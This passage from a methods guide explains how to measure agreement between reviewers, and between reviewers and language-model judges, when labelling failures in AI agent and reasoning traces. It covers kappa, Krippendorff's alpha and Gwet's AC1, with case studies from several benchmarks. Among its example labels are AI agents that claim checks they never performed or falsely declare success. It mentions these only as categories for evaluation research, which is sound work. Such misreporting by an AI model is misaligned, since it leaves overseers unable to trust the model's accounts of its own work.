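kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70

Kappa is negative when reviewers agree less often than they would by chance. It was close to zero for the physicians who looked for biases in eight cases. With more than two categories, chance agreement is the sum of *ab* over all of them, where *a* and *b* are the proportions of cases that the two reviewers put in a given category.

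*Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) describes kappa as meant for situations where two people independently put every case into one of a fixed set of categories and all disagreements are equally serious. Reviews of AI traces often don't meet these conditions because a third reviewer joins, some traces are read by only one reviewer, or confusing two neighbouring labels matters less than confusing two distant ones.

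### More reviewers, missing labels and near misses

Statisticians have adapted kappa to each of these situations. All the statistics in the table except Krippendorff's alpha use the formula above, but they differ in how they calculate agreement or chance agreement. Here *p* is a category's share of all the reviewers' decisions.

| Statistic | When to consider it | Chance term | Main assumptions |
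|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two reviewers label every trace | Sum of *ab* over the categories | Each reviewer has their own rate; all disagreements are equally serious |
| Fleiss's kappa | Three or more reviewers label each trace, always the same number | Sum of *p*² | All reviewers share one underlying rate |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Reviewers label different subsets, or some labels are missing | Expected disagreement between labels paired at random | Reviewers are interchangeable; labels are not missing because a trace was hard |
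| Weighted kappa | Two reviewers, and some disagreements are worse than others | As for Cohen's kappa, with partial credit | The weights reflect how serious each disagreement is |
| Gwet's AC1 | A label is very rare or very common (disputed) | 2*p*(1 − *p*) for two categories | Chance agreement arises only where a reviewer guesses |

To see how Fleiss's kappa works, suppose three reviewers read 100 traces. All three apply a label to 20 traces, two apply it to 10, one applies it to 10, and nobody applies it to the other 60. All three pairs of reviewers agree on the 80 unanimous traces, and one pair in three agrees on the 20 split traces, so average agreement is (80 × 1 + 20 × 1/3) ÷ 100 = 0.867. The reviewers apply the label in 90 of their 300 decisions, so chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 and Fleiss's kappa is 0.68. The calculation uses only the number of votes for each category on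 each trace, so different people can read different traces.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers make a yes-or-no judgment on 10 items and agree on six. Alpha is only 0.095 because most of their answers were "no", so they would be expected to agree on more than half the items by chance. In a larger example, four observers rate 12 items, and 7 of the 48 ratings are missing. An item with only one rating is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with, but every other rating counts. Alpha is 0.743 if any mismatch counts as a full disagreement, and 0.849 if the ratings are treated as numbers and small differences count for less. Anyone publishing an alpha therefore needs to state how they measured difference.

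*Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) gives partial credit for near misses, including those between ordered categories. Fleiss and colleagues work through 200 invented cases in three categories. Ordinary kappa is 0.429. Weighted kappa is 0.508 when confusing the second and third categories gets two-thirds credit and confusing the first and third gets four-ninths. Such weights could suit reviewers who grade errors as minor, moderate or serious, or whose manual has two labels that lead to the same repair. The evaluator has to fix the weights before seeing the labels, because generous weights chosen afterwards can raise measured agreement for almost any set of reviewers.

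Merging categories can have a similar effect. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives a table of 366 pairs of ratings on a scale from poor to excellent, with a kappa of 0.13. Combining "poor" with "fair" raises it to 0.19, and then combining "good" with "excellent" raises it to 0.31, although the ratings are the same. So a kappa of 0.8 on three broad families of error isn't better than 0.7 on the 14 labels inside them.

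### When a label is rare

Suppose the same two reviewers also look for *claimed a check it did not perform*, which turns out to be much rarer.

| | B applies the label | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A applies the label | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| A does not | 5 | 188 | 193 |
| Total | 7 | 193 | 200 |

Raw agreement is 190 ÷ 200 = 0.95, higher than for the common label. But each reviewer leaves 96.5% of traces unlabelled, so chance agreement is 0.035² + 0.965² = 0.9325, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.9325) ÷ (1 − 0.9325), or about 0.26. Krippendorff's alpha is also 0.26. Agreement on positive cases, which leaves out the 188 traces that neither reviewer labelled, is:

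positive agreement = 2 × both ÷ (2 × both + only A + only B) = 4 ÷ 14 = 0.29

In other words, when one reviewer applies the label, the other has applied it 29% of the time.

Statisticians disagree about whether the low kappa reflects a problem with the reviewers or with kappa itself. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) attributes it to kappa. In an example with 125 people, two raters agree that 118 have a trait and disagree about the other seven. Raw agreement is 0.944, but Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, is slightly below zero.

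Gwet argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement because it treats every decision as a possible guess. In Gwet's model, a rater either knows the answer or guesses by tossing a fair coin, and agreement is due to chance only if at least one rater guessed. Raters who always guessed would apply a label to half the cases, so a rarely used label suggests little guessing. Gwet estimates the share of cases with a guess as 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 13.5% for the rare label above. Raters agree by chance in half of those cases, so chance agreement is 6.8% and AC1 is (0.95 − 0.068) ÷ (1 − 0.068), or about 0.95.

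Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2*p*(1 − *p*) is also the probability that two unrelated raters with the same rate *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as a label gets rarer, even if the raters label independently. In their example, two raters each find a trait in 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the minimum possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Similarly, if A and B had each applied the rare label to seven traces with none in common, AC1 would still be 0.92.

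Gwet also ran simulations in which 95% of cases had the trait and each rater guessed on 5% of them. Kappa fell short of the true reliability by 32% to 39%, while AC1 was within 1% of it. Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet defined the "true" reliability using the model that AC1 is derived from, so AC1 was bound to be closer.

The best argument for Gwet's side is that kappa changes with prevalence even when the reviewers' accuracy doesn't. Suppose two reviewers each judge 90% of traces correctly, whether or not the error is present. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.64 if half the traces contain the error and 0.25 if 5% do. The reviewers are equally accurate on both sets, but when they label a trace as containing the error, that label is less trustworthy on the second. Among 1,000 traces with 50 errors, each reviewer would apply the label to 45 traces that contain the error and 95 that don't,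 so about two-thirds of the labels would be false alarms. The lower kappa reflects this, whereas AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76.

Gwet's model also fits trace review poorly. Most reviewers who aren't sure whether an agent claimed a check it never made would leave the label off rather than guess at random. Reviewers who overlook the false claim will also leave it off, without feeling any doubt. Two reviewers can therefore agree on nearly every trace because neither looked closely enough.

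An evaluator should publish all four counts for each label, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from them. Positive agreement is the most useful summary figure for a rare label, since people use the label to find the traces that have it. The evaluator should also report kappa, because positive agreement doesn't correct for chance and is high by default when reviewers apply a label to almost everything. Raw agreement is fine as a supplement. AC1 can help readers compare the result with studies that report only AC1, but reporting only the rare label's AC1 of 0.95 would hide the fact that the reviewers shared two of twelve cases.

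### How many traces the figure needs

A kappa from a small sample can be far from the value that more traces would give. Its approximate standard error for *n* traces is:

standard error = √(raw agreement × (1 − raw agreement) ÷ *n*) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of kappa. For the common label, with raw agreement of 0.85 and chance agreement of 0.50, kappa is 0.70 regardless of the number of traces, but the width of the interval varies a great deal with that number.

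| Traces | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | ± 0.36 | 0.34 to 1.00 |
| 50 | ± 0.20 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 200 | ± 0.10 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

A team that labels 15 traces and gets an agreement score of 0.70 can't tell whether its manual is excellent or poor, because the margin of error is too wide. Halving that margin takes four times as many traces.

Cohen originally proposed this shortcut, and Fleiss and colleagues showed that it usually makes the interval too wide. Their corrected formula gives the same margin for the common label, which each reviewer applies to half the traces, but reduces the margin for the rare label from 0.45 to 0.32. The rare label's interval, from −0.06 to 0.58, still includes zero, so 200 traces aren't enough to show that the reviewers agree more than chance would predict. If they had agreed on three cases instead of two and still labelled seven each, kappa would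 have been 0.41. The evaluator can add traces that are likely to contain the error, such as those in which the agent mentions a check. Kappa will probably be higher in this enriched sample, so the evaluator should report it separately.

All these formulas treat each decision as independent evidence. If reviewers judge 10 steps in each of 20 traces, they make 200 decisions, but a misunderstanding about the task may affect all 10 steps of a trace. The simplest remedy is to resample whole traces. A computer draws 20 traces at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa from all their steps. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the kappa values.

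*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can spot faulty steps in medical reasoning. Pairs of physicians marked 5,763 steps in 1,000 reasoning chains, with a kappa of 0.691. Resampling whole chains gave an interval from 0.669 to 0.713, a margin of 0.022. Treating every step as independent would have given a margin of about 0.019, so accounting for dependence between steps made only a modest difference. The difference could be much larger for agent traces in which one early error affects dozens of later steps.

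Even a correct confidence interval for agreement usually covers only the uncertainty from the choice of traces. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of reviewers, as Gwet (2008) points out in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*. Two colleagues who trained together might score 0.70 for agreement on 200 traces, yet that score might be a poor guide to how well two strangers would agree using the same manual. Adding reviewers fixes this, since adding traces reduces only the uncertainty from the choice of traces.

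### Sets of labels, locations and pooled figures

When a trace can carry several labels, two reviewers may partly agree. Suppose A gives the duplicate-rows trace the labels *noted fact not used* and *claimed a check it did not perform*, and B gives it only the first. The Jaccard overlap is the number of labels they share divided by the number that either of them used:

Jaccard overlap = shared labels ÷ all labels used by either = 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5

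An evaluator can measure agreement by how much two reviewers' sets of labels overlap on each trace, averaged over all traces. Requiring identical sets would give a score of zero to reviewers who agreed on only some of the labels. When neither reviewer labels a trace, counting it as perfect agreement is reasonable, but these traces will dominate the average if most traces are free of errors. Reporting a second average for traces with at least one label helps. To allow for chance, the evaluator can calculate Krippendorff's alpha with 1 minus the overlap as the measure of disagreement.

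In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark every type of error in models' answers to 46 medical calculation questions. Experts and non-experts agreed 76.1% of the time on whether the model had taken a wrong value from the patient's notes, 95.7% on arithmetic errors and 100% on missing values. The paper describes these figures as Jaccard overlaps, but each corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 46. A question therefore seems to have counted as agreement when neither annotator marked the error type. If so, the 100% could mean that annotators found the same missing values or that they found hardly any. The figures are also not corrected for chance agreement.

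Agreement on where an error occurred should be measured separately. Suppose reviewer A marks only step 10 of a 50-step trace and reviewer B marks only step 30. They agree on 48 of the 50 steps, or 96%, but they have found different errors. This is the rare-label problem again, and positive agreement, which is zero here, describes the result better. Evaluators sometimes count marks within one step of each other as a match, because one reviewer may mark an error in a plan while the other marks the same error in the action that follows. This tolerance makes little difference in a 50-step trace, but in a seven-step trace it can cover three of the steps, so chance matches become common.

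To find out what to improve, the evaluator first calculates how often two reviewers marked the same step, and then, for the steps both marked, how often they chose the same label. If reviewers mark different steps, they may need more time, better tools or clearer rules about what counts as an error. They need better definitions of the labels if they mark the same steps but label them differently.

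A single agreement figure for a whole taxonomy can mislead even if it is calculated correctly. The reviewers in the two tables above reached a kappa of 0.70 on the common label and 0.26 on the rare one. When all 400 decisions are pooled, the reviewers agree on 360 and kappa is 0.74, higher than for either label. This is because knowing that one error is common and the other rare counts as agreement beyond chance in the pooled calculation, though the reviewers could have learned that from a summary without reading any traces. Evaluators should therefore report agreement for each label.

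### Before and after discussion

Reviewers nearly always agree more after they discuss their disagreements. One may have realized they missed a step, both may have learned how to read a rule, or one may have given in to the more confident reviewer. Discussion often improves the labels, but agreement measured afterwards doesn't show how often two people would agree if they used the same manual independently.

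In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) developed labels for reasoning that may lead language models to socially biased answers. Two of the researchers labelled 12 traces, refined the instructions, definitions and examples, and then calculated agreement on the same 12 traces again.

| Label | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|
| Group assumption | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Outside demographic knowledge | 0.75 | 1.00 |
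| Overthinking | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Unresolved | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Bias acknowledgement | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Outside topical knowledge | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Meta reflection | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The left-hand column is more informative because it shows which definitions two researchers initially understood differently. The right-hand column shows that they settled their differences on traces they had already seen. Some of the improvement probably came from better rules. For instance, the definition of *overthinking* now covers a model that returns to the same answer options more than three times, which a reviewer can count. But the researchers may also have remembered their earlier decisions about each trace.

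Twelve traces would be too few even if they had been new. Perfect agreement on 12 fresh traces is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true disagreement rate of up to 22%. For a label that applies to half the traces, that rate would give a kappa of about 0.56. An eighth label, *missing logic*, has no kappa because the sample contained no examples of it, which makes chance agreement 1 and the formula zero divided by zero.

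The two researchers then labeled 100 more traces independently and describe their agreement as strong. Those traces are a much better test, so their kappas are the ones to publish for each label. One sign that the pilot's perfect scores were fragile is that the team later dropped *Unresolved*, which had risen from 0.31 to 1.00, because a judge model could not apply it as the researchers did. MAST's 0.88 is evidence of intermediate strength, since its annotators drew new traces for each round but had written the definitions together.

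Zheng and colleagues calculated MedPRMBench's kappa of 0.691 from the physicians' first, independent answers, before a second physician checked the labels and a vote among three models filtered the corrections. The figure is based on 1,000 chains, so it is far more precise than an estimate from 12 traces could be. It is lower than all the "after" figures for BiasTrace, but that doesn't mean the physicians were less reliable.

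However, both physicians in a pair saw the same proposed labels, which came from a program that had inserted errors into sound reasoning and labeled the faulty steps. Any labels a physician accepted became that physician's answer, so two physicians who accepted everything without reading would have agreed perfectly.

Physicians who accept proposals without much thought could inflate the measured agreement. Suppose both do so in 40% of chains and agree on 75% of steps in the rest. Overall agreement is then 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.85, and with chance agreement of 0.50, kappa is 0.70. In the chains they examined, kappa is only 0.50. The true share of unexamined proposals may be much smaller, but we can't tell from the published figure. That figure also measures only agreement on whether a step was wrong, not on which of the benchmark's 14 error types applied. Zheng and colleagues could estimate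 the effect of the proposals by having some physicians label the same chains without them.

The safest procedure for an evaluator writing a manual is to have reviewers label a batch independently, save their labels, and calculate agreement before they discuss them. The reviewers then discuss their disagreements and revise the manual. Having them label a new batch of traces independently tests whether the revision worked. Adjudicated labels can serve as the final data, but the agreement figure published with them should come from the last independently labeled batch.

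### How much agreement is enough

Many papers interpret kappa with bands that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.01 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. They did not derive the boundaries from the consequences of disagreement, and the bands do not account for the number of categories, the prevalence of the label or the width of the interval. With 50 traces, the interval around 0.70 runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect".

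Applying the bands to AC1 is even more misleading, because the same ratings can get a better description than they would with kappa. Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, had pairs of raters diagnose personality disorders. One pair's ratings of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). For the rare label above, the description would change from "fair" to "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke want researchers to stop using the bands for AC1, because Landis and Koch meant them for kappa.

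The threshold for acceptable agreement should depend on the consequences of a wrong label. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth marks in baby teeth, notes that agreement considered good in psychology may be unacceptable in medicine or forensics. Similarly, agreement that is good enough for one use of a failure taxonomy may be too low for another.

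Reviewers can compare two models on a common error even if their agreement is fairly low. Suppose the label applies to about half the traces, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent of one another and equally likely in both directions. Labelling errors multiply the true gap between the models by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which Gwet's formulas imply is the square root of kappa in this case. Reviewers would therefore measure a true gap of 10 points as 8.4 points with a kappa of 0.70, and as 6.3 points with a kappa of 0.40. To detect the gap as reliably as perfect reviewers could, they would need roughly 1 ÷ kappa times as many traces, or 2.5 times as many at 0.40. That may be less work than perfecting the manual. But if the reviewers share a prejudice about one model's style, they can have a high kappa and still get the comparison wrong.

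Two reviewers can report the same rate for an error and still leave its true rate uncertain. A and B each found the rare error in 3.5% of traces, but they agreed on only two of those traces, so the true number could easily be two, twelve or more. To estimate it, an evaluator needs to know how many cases reviewers miss and how many they label wrongly, and kappa doesn't separate the two.

An engineer who plans to change an agent because of a label on a particular trace needs to know how often a second reviewer would reject that label. B rejected the common label on 15 of the 100 traces where A applied it. That rate may be acceptable for a change that takes little work and is easy to reverse. If the change takes a lot of work, two reviewers should read every trace that supports it, and the engineer should rerun the trace to test the cause.

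The evaluator should choose a threshold before calculating agreement, then compare it with the lower end of the confidence interval. A team that requires agreement of at least 0.60 and expects about 0.70 needs around 200 traces for a label that applies to half of them.

### Why reviewers disagree

A low kappa may come from a vague definition, a careless reviewer or a trace that supports more than one reading. An evaluator can't tell from kappa alone what to fix, but each cause leaves a different pattern in the labels.

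| Cause | Where the disagreements fall | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague definition | On one label or pair of labels, for most reviewers | Reviewers cite the same evidence but read the rule differently | Rewrite the rule and test it on new traces |
| Careless reviewer | Across many labels, mostly involving one person | The reviewer misses clear cases and contradicts their own earlier labels on hidden repeats | Retrain or replace the reviewer, and have someone reread the traces |
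| Ambiguous trace | On particular traces, for several reviewers | Reviewers agree on what the rule means but not on whether the trace meets it | Use *unclear* if evidence is missing; otherwise keep the split |

The definition was vague enough that one reviewer counted mentioning duplicate rows in the final report as using the fact. That reviewer would label such traces the same way every time and defend the choice. A reviewer who had carelessly missed the note at step 2 would usually concede once someone pointed it out. If the trace doesn't include the code that calculated the average, no rule can settle whether the agent removed the duplicates.

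With three or more reviewers, the coordinator can calculate kappa for each pair. If reviewers A and B reach 0.75 but each reaches only about 0.40 with C, C is the outlier. C may still be right, for example if only C opened the tool outputs, so the coordinator should check the evidence before removing anyone.

Asking reviewers how sure they are also helps. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients and agreed on a specific diagnosis in 54% of cases, and in 81% of the cases where both were certain. Low confidence may therefore indicate a hard case. If two reviewers are both certain and still disagree, it is more likely that they understand the label differently, so those disagreements are worth discussing first.

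Some annotation researchers argue that evaluators should keep some of the disagreement between reviewers. A clinician and an engineer can carefully read the same manual and trace and still disagree about whether an agent had enough evidence to stop looking. Forcing them to choose one label makes the data look more certain than the experts are. It also hides which traces careful reviewers disagree on, and those traces are poor material for training or testing a judge model.

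Teams can keep every reviewer's original label alongside the adjudicated one. This addresses the concerns that engineers need a result they can act on and that split votes can be blamed on difficult traces when the reviewing was careless. In the example with three reviewers, all three applied the label to 20 traces, at least two applied it to 30, and at least one applied it to 40. An evaluator could use the majority figure of 30% and report the range from 20% to 40%. The team should reread the 20 split traces, correct oversights and clarify the rules, then leave any remaining disagreements in the data.

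## Using language models to apply the labels

Reviewers might read only 200 of an evaluator's 10,000 traces. A judge model can label all of them, so the evaluator can count errors too rare to show up in a small sample. But like any reviewer, the model may apply the manual in its own way, and if it misapplies a rule, it will do so thousands of times. The evaluator has to measure how well the model's labels agree with people's labels before relying on its counts.

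### Setting up and checking a judge

The judge's prompt should contain the manual entries the reviewers used, including the exclusions and near misses. Labelled examples also help. When Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 apply the 14 failure modes of MAST, adding examples from their human-labelled traces raised its agreement with the experts from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.77. The judge should get the same information as the reviewers, so the prompt should leave out the score and the reference answer if the reviewers worked without them.

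For each label, the judge should quote the passage that supports it and give the step number. For *noted fact not used*, it should quote both the step that states the fact and the step that ignores it. A program can confirm that the quotations appear in the trace, and a reviewer can then check the label without rereading the whole trace. The judge can still quote accurately and choose the wrong label, so quotations only make mistakes easier to find. The judge should also be able to choose *unclear*, as the manual allows.

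To test the judge, the evaluator divides the human-labelled traces into two sets. The first is for improving the prompt and supplying examples. The evaluator leaves the second untouched until the prompt is final, then uses it to calculate the published agreement between the judge and the human labels. If the evaluator changes the prompt after seeing the second set, the next test needs newly labelled traces.

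Evaluators should also repeat the test when they change models. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, Basu (2026) had models sort questions about patients' health records by the number of reasoning steps they require. On a sample of 50 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the majority vote of three physicians at a kappa of 0.916, while GPT-4o matched it at 0.311. The paper also reports that only 37 of the questions had a clear majority, which makes the first figure less certain, but the difference between the models is very large. When Claude labelled the sample again with the same prompt, it matched its own earlier labels at 0.787. Evaluators should also record the model's exact version and the date. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* notes that some model names are aliases rather than fixed versions, so the model behind a name can change without notice.

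Judges leave some traces unlabelled. The Harbor team lost 1.6% of its trials this way, mostly because the traces were too long for the judge to process. Since long traces often come from hard tasks, the evaluator should report how many traces were left unlabelled for each model.

### The Compositional Collapse study

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (November 2026) shows how much can go wrong with a judge that looks sound. The study began as a count of failure types. Twelve models solved mathematical word problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 usable records. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, compared each answer with the reference answer and looked for evidence of three types of failure, quoting the evidence or writing "none".

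The duplicate-rows trace would fit two of the types. In *Compositional Collapse*, the model notices a required part of the problem and then drops or misapplies it, which is much like *noted fact not used*. In *Reasoning Drift*, the early steps are correct and a later step introduces an error that spreads through the rest. In the trace, the agent correctly notes the duplicates at step 2, then spoils the result by ignoring them at step 5.

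A program gave each of the 1,546 failures a single label by testing for the types in a fixed order, starting with Collapse. Collapse was the most common label in all twelve models. But 775 of the failures (50.1%) had evidence of more than one type, and in 761 of those the two types were Collapse and Drift. When the researcher tested for Drift first, it became the most common label in eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible orders, Collapse's share ranged from 26.4% (only failures with no evidence of another type) to 76.4% (every failure with any evidence of Collapse).

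Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the judge, was the only model whose most common failure stayed the same. It may separate its errors more cleanly than the other models, or it may have judged its own work more favourably. The study's results can't be used to determine which explanation is correct.

Recording every type with evidence, instead of one label per failure, removes the problem of order. It does not help if the judge's evidence is wrong, so the researcher had native speakers, one for each of the eleven languages, read 179 of the records. They agreed with the judge almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.932). For the 142 answers they considered wrong, they also decided whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

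| | Person applies Collapse | Person does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge applies Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge does not | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 answers, so raw agreement is 72 ÷ 142 = 0.507. The judge applied the label to 66.2% of the answers and the people to 36.6%, which gives:

chance agreement = (0.662 × 0.366) + (0.338 × 0.634) = 0.457

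kappa = (0.507 − 0.457) ÷ (1 − 0.457) = 0.093

Gwet's AC1 is also close to zero, at 0.015, so the choice of statistic makes no difference. If the human labels were correct, the judge applied the label to 73% of the true cases and 62% of the others. At those rates, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two models would appear as about 1 point. This estimate is rough because the researcher balanced the sample by the judge's labels.

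A kappa of 0.093 could mean that nobody can apply the category consistently or that this judge applies it oddly. The researcher had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers without seeing the earlier labels. These second reviewers chose "unclear" for 21 answers. On the other 121, kappa between the two sets of reviewers was 0.659 (95% interval 0.514 to 0.785), while kappa between the judge and either set was no higher than 0.094. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so the judge was the cause of the low agreement.

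The researcher then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the exact instructions the people had received and had it label the 142 answers again. It labelled 26 of them "unclear". The table compares this new judge with the original one on the 106 answers that the new judge and both sets of people labelled yes or no.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Original prompt and second reviewers | 0.147 |
| Human instructions and second reviewers | 0.636 |
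| Human instructions and first reviewers | 0.537 |
| Original prompt and human instructions (same model) | 0.197 |

With the human instructions, the model agreed with the second reviewers almost as well as the first reviewers had. Leaving out the answers it marked unclear may have raised agreement a little, but hardly enough to explain the rise from 0.147. This was a fair test of the instructions because nobody had tuned them on these answers.

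The two prompts differed in four ways. The original definition covered parts of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the people's covered only those it had noticed. The original judge had to look for every type of failure in every record, which may have encouraged it to find something. The people answered one yes-or-no question about answers they already considered wrong. They also had an example, which the judge did not. Finally, the original prompt told the judge to work from the reference answer. The experiment changed all four at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

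A second judge model would not have exposed the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the original prompt, agreed with the original judge at 0.333 on the 121 answers but with the people at no more than 0.090. An evaluator who had only the two models' labels might have concluded that the category was somewhat vague and that both models were applying it as well as its vagueness allowed.

### Mistranslated problems counted as reasoning failures

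The original judge applied the Collapse label 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers did. When the researcher split the disagreements by language, most of the excess came from Telugu, Swahili and Bengali. The researcher therefore looked closely at one group of problems, which supplied all the Bengali and Telugu answers.

In these problems, Ibrahim has dogs that each have "13 puppies with spots", and the model has to work out what percentage of all the puppies are spotted. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots". The reference answer counts Ibrahim's 702 puppies as spotted and comes to 801 ÷ 900, or 89%. A model that correctly solves the translated problem gets 99 ÷ 900, or 11%. All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages.

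The judge had the reference answer as well as the translated question, and it treated the difference between 11% and 89% as a dropped detail. It labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers in the human sample as Collapse, while the first reviewers gave that label to 4 and the second reviewers to 8. One of the second reviewers explained, without being asked, that the model had counted the 702 puppies as unspotted "because spots were not mentioned". The judge supported its labels with real quotations, but they came from sound reasoning about a different problem.

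An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation found some other mistakes, such as a Chinese version with 500 vacant apartments instead of 40. It could not find this one because the number 13 was still there. So an evaluator should check the tasks beforehand and also read the traces behind any large gap between a judge and people.

Outside this group of problems, the judge used the Collapse label only 1.17 times as often as the people did (56.5% and 48.2% of answers). But agreement on individual answers was still poor, with a kappa of 0.180, so comparing only the rates would have made the judge look much better than it was. Within the group, the two bad translations do not fully explain the judge's higher rate, because it also applied the label far more often than the people did in languages with sound translations, although most of those answers were in Telugu, which the researcher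 had reviewed personally.

The study is small. Its problems are all school mathematics and come from only eight underlying structures, with different numbers filled in. Each language had one reviewer per round, so the results can't distinguish a strict Swahili reviewer from a peculiarity of the Swahili answers. Both rounds used the same definition and example, and the human reviewers may have agreed partly because the example led them to the same narrow reading. The results are good evidence that a prompt can ruin a model's judgments, but they don't show how often that happens with other labels.

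### Two panels and a judge in Harbor-Index

The Harbor team tested its judge on agents rather than word problems. Two separate panels of three people labelled 182 failed trials, with a pooled kappa of 0.66 across 18 candidate categories. The team kept the twelve categories with a kappa of at least 0.5. It gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each trace along with the task, the test code, a correct solution and the twelve definitions. Gemini listed up to three categories per trace, with a citation for each, and its labels had a kappa of 0.51.

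That figure is probably too high for new trials. The team revised the category definitions over 14 rounds to improve the judge's agreement on these same 182 trials, and had no unused trials left for a final test. The paper also reports that the judge's average kappa on its six best categories was 0.61, close to the panels' 0.71, and concludes that the judge's labels in those categories are as good as a person's. But the team chose those six because the judge had scored well on them in these trials, and some of those scores may have been partly due to luck.

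The comparison between 0.51 and 0.66 is less direct than it seems, because the team measured the judge against the union of the two panels' labels, counting a category as present if either panel had applied it. The union includes errors that one panel overlooked, but it also includes every false alarm. The paper treats 0.66 as a ceiling, but agreement with the union can be higher. In the earlier example of *noted fact not used*, reviewers A and B each labelled 100 of 200 traces and had a kappa of 0.70. Their union contains 115 traces, and A's kappa with it is 0.85 because it includes all of A's labels.

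According to the team's notes on the 14 rounds, changing one definition in the prompt at a time worked better than changing several, because neighbouring categories can fit the same cases. When the team tightened *false success claim*, for agents that see their own check pass and wrongly declare success, some of its cases moved to *unverified claim*, for agents that never run a proper check. Longer instructions could also make the judge worse. With the original short definition, the judge reached a kappa of 0.48 on *agent timeout*. After the team added a paragraph giving this category priority, the judge never chose it.

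The team also tried asking about each category in a separate call. This took twelve times as many calls and gave worse results than a single prompt with all twelve definitions. In the Collapse study, however, the judge did better with a single question. The results may differ because the Harbor judge had to choose the best-fitting categories, up to a maximum of three, while the original Collapse judge could find evidence for everything. An evaluator can try both designs on the first set of human-labelled traces.

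### Agreeing with the majority

A language model judge can agree with a group of experts more than the experts agree with one another. In Basu's study, GPT-4o mini graded models' answers to questions about health records as correct or incorrect. Three physicians then graded 79 of the answers. Their agreement with one another was 0.566, while the judge's agreement with their majority vote was 0.911.

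This can happen because a majority vote removes mistakes that only one physician makes. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are correct, and each of three physicians misjudges five correct and five incorrect answers, with no two physicians misjudging the same answer. Any two physicians then disagree on 20 answers, so their kappa is 0.60. But at least two of the three are right about every answer, so the majority is right about all 100, and a judge that makes no mistakes agrees with it perfectly.

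Comparing 0.911 with 0.566 therefore exaggerates the judge's advantage. It is fairer to compare the judge with each physician separately. In the invented example, the judge would agree with each physician at 0.80, still above 0.60 but by a smaller margin.

A vote can also hide a disagreement about standards. In another check, two physicians graded 100 answers. One accepted an answer if its core matched the reference answer, and the other required complete agreement in substance. The lenient physician accepted 26% of the answers, the strict one 13% and the judge 14%. The judge's agreement was 0.957 with the strict physician and 0.572 with the lenient one, which is close to the physicians' agreement with each other (0.559). Basu had chosen the strict standard beforehand and takes the 0.957 as the main evidence for the judge. That is reasonable for the study's purpose, but the figure only shows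 that the judge applies the strict standard, and the standard itself could still be wrong. Under the lenient standard, the models' accuracy on these answers would be twice as high.

These kappas all measure agreement on whether an answer was correct, which is easier to decide than what went wrong, so an evaluator can't use the 0.911 to justify a judge's error labels. When labeling the type of error, the judge matched the physicians on 89% of reasoning errors, 83% of omissions and 73% of hallucinations. Each percentage comes from few cases, since there were only 79 answers in all, and none is corrected for chance agreement.

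### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Once an evaluator knows how often a judge misses errors and how often it raises false alarms, the rule that links reported and true rates can run in reverse:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

MAST's automated annotator, o1 with examples in its prompt, had an accuracy of 0.94, a recall (or sensitivity) of 0.77 and a precision of 0.833, meaning that 83.3% of the labels it applied were right. Cemri and colleagues do not give its specificity, but it can be calculated from the other three figures.

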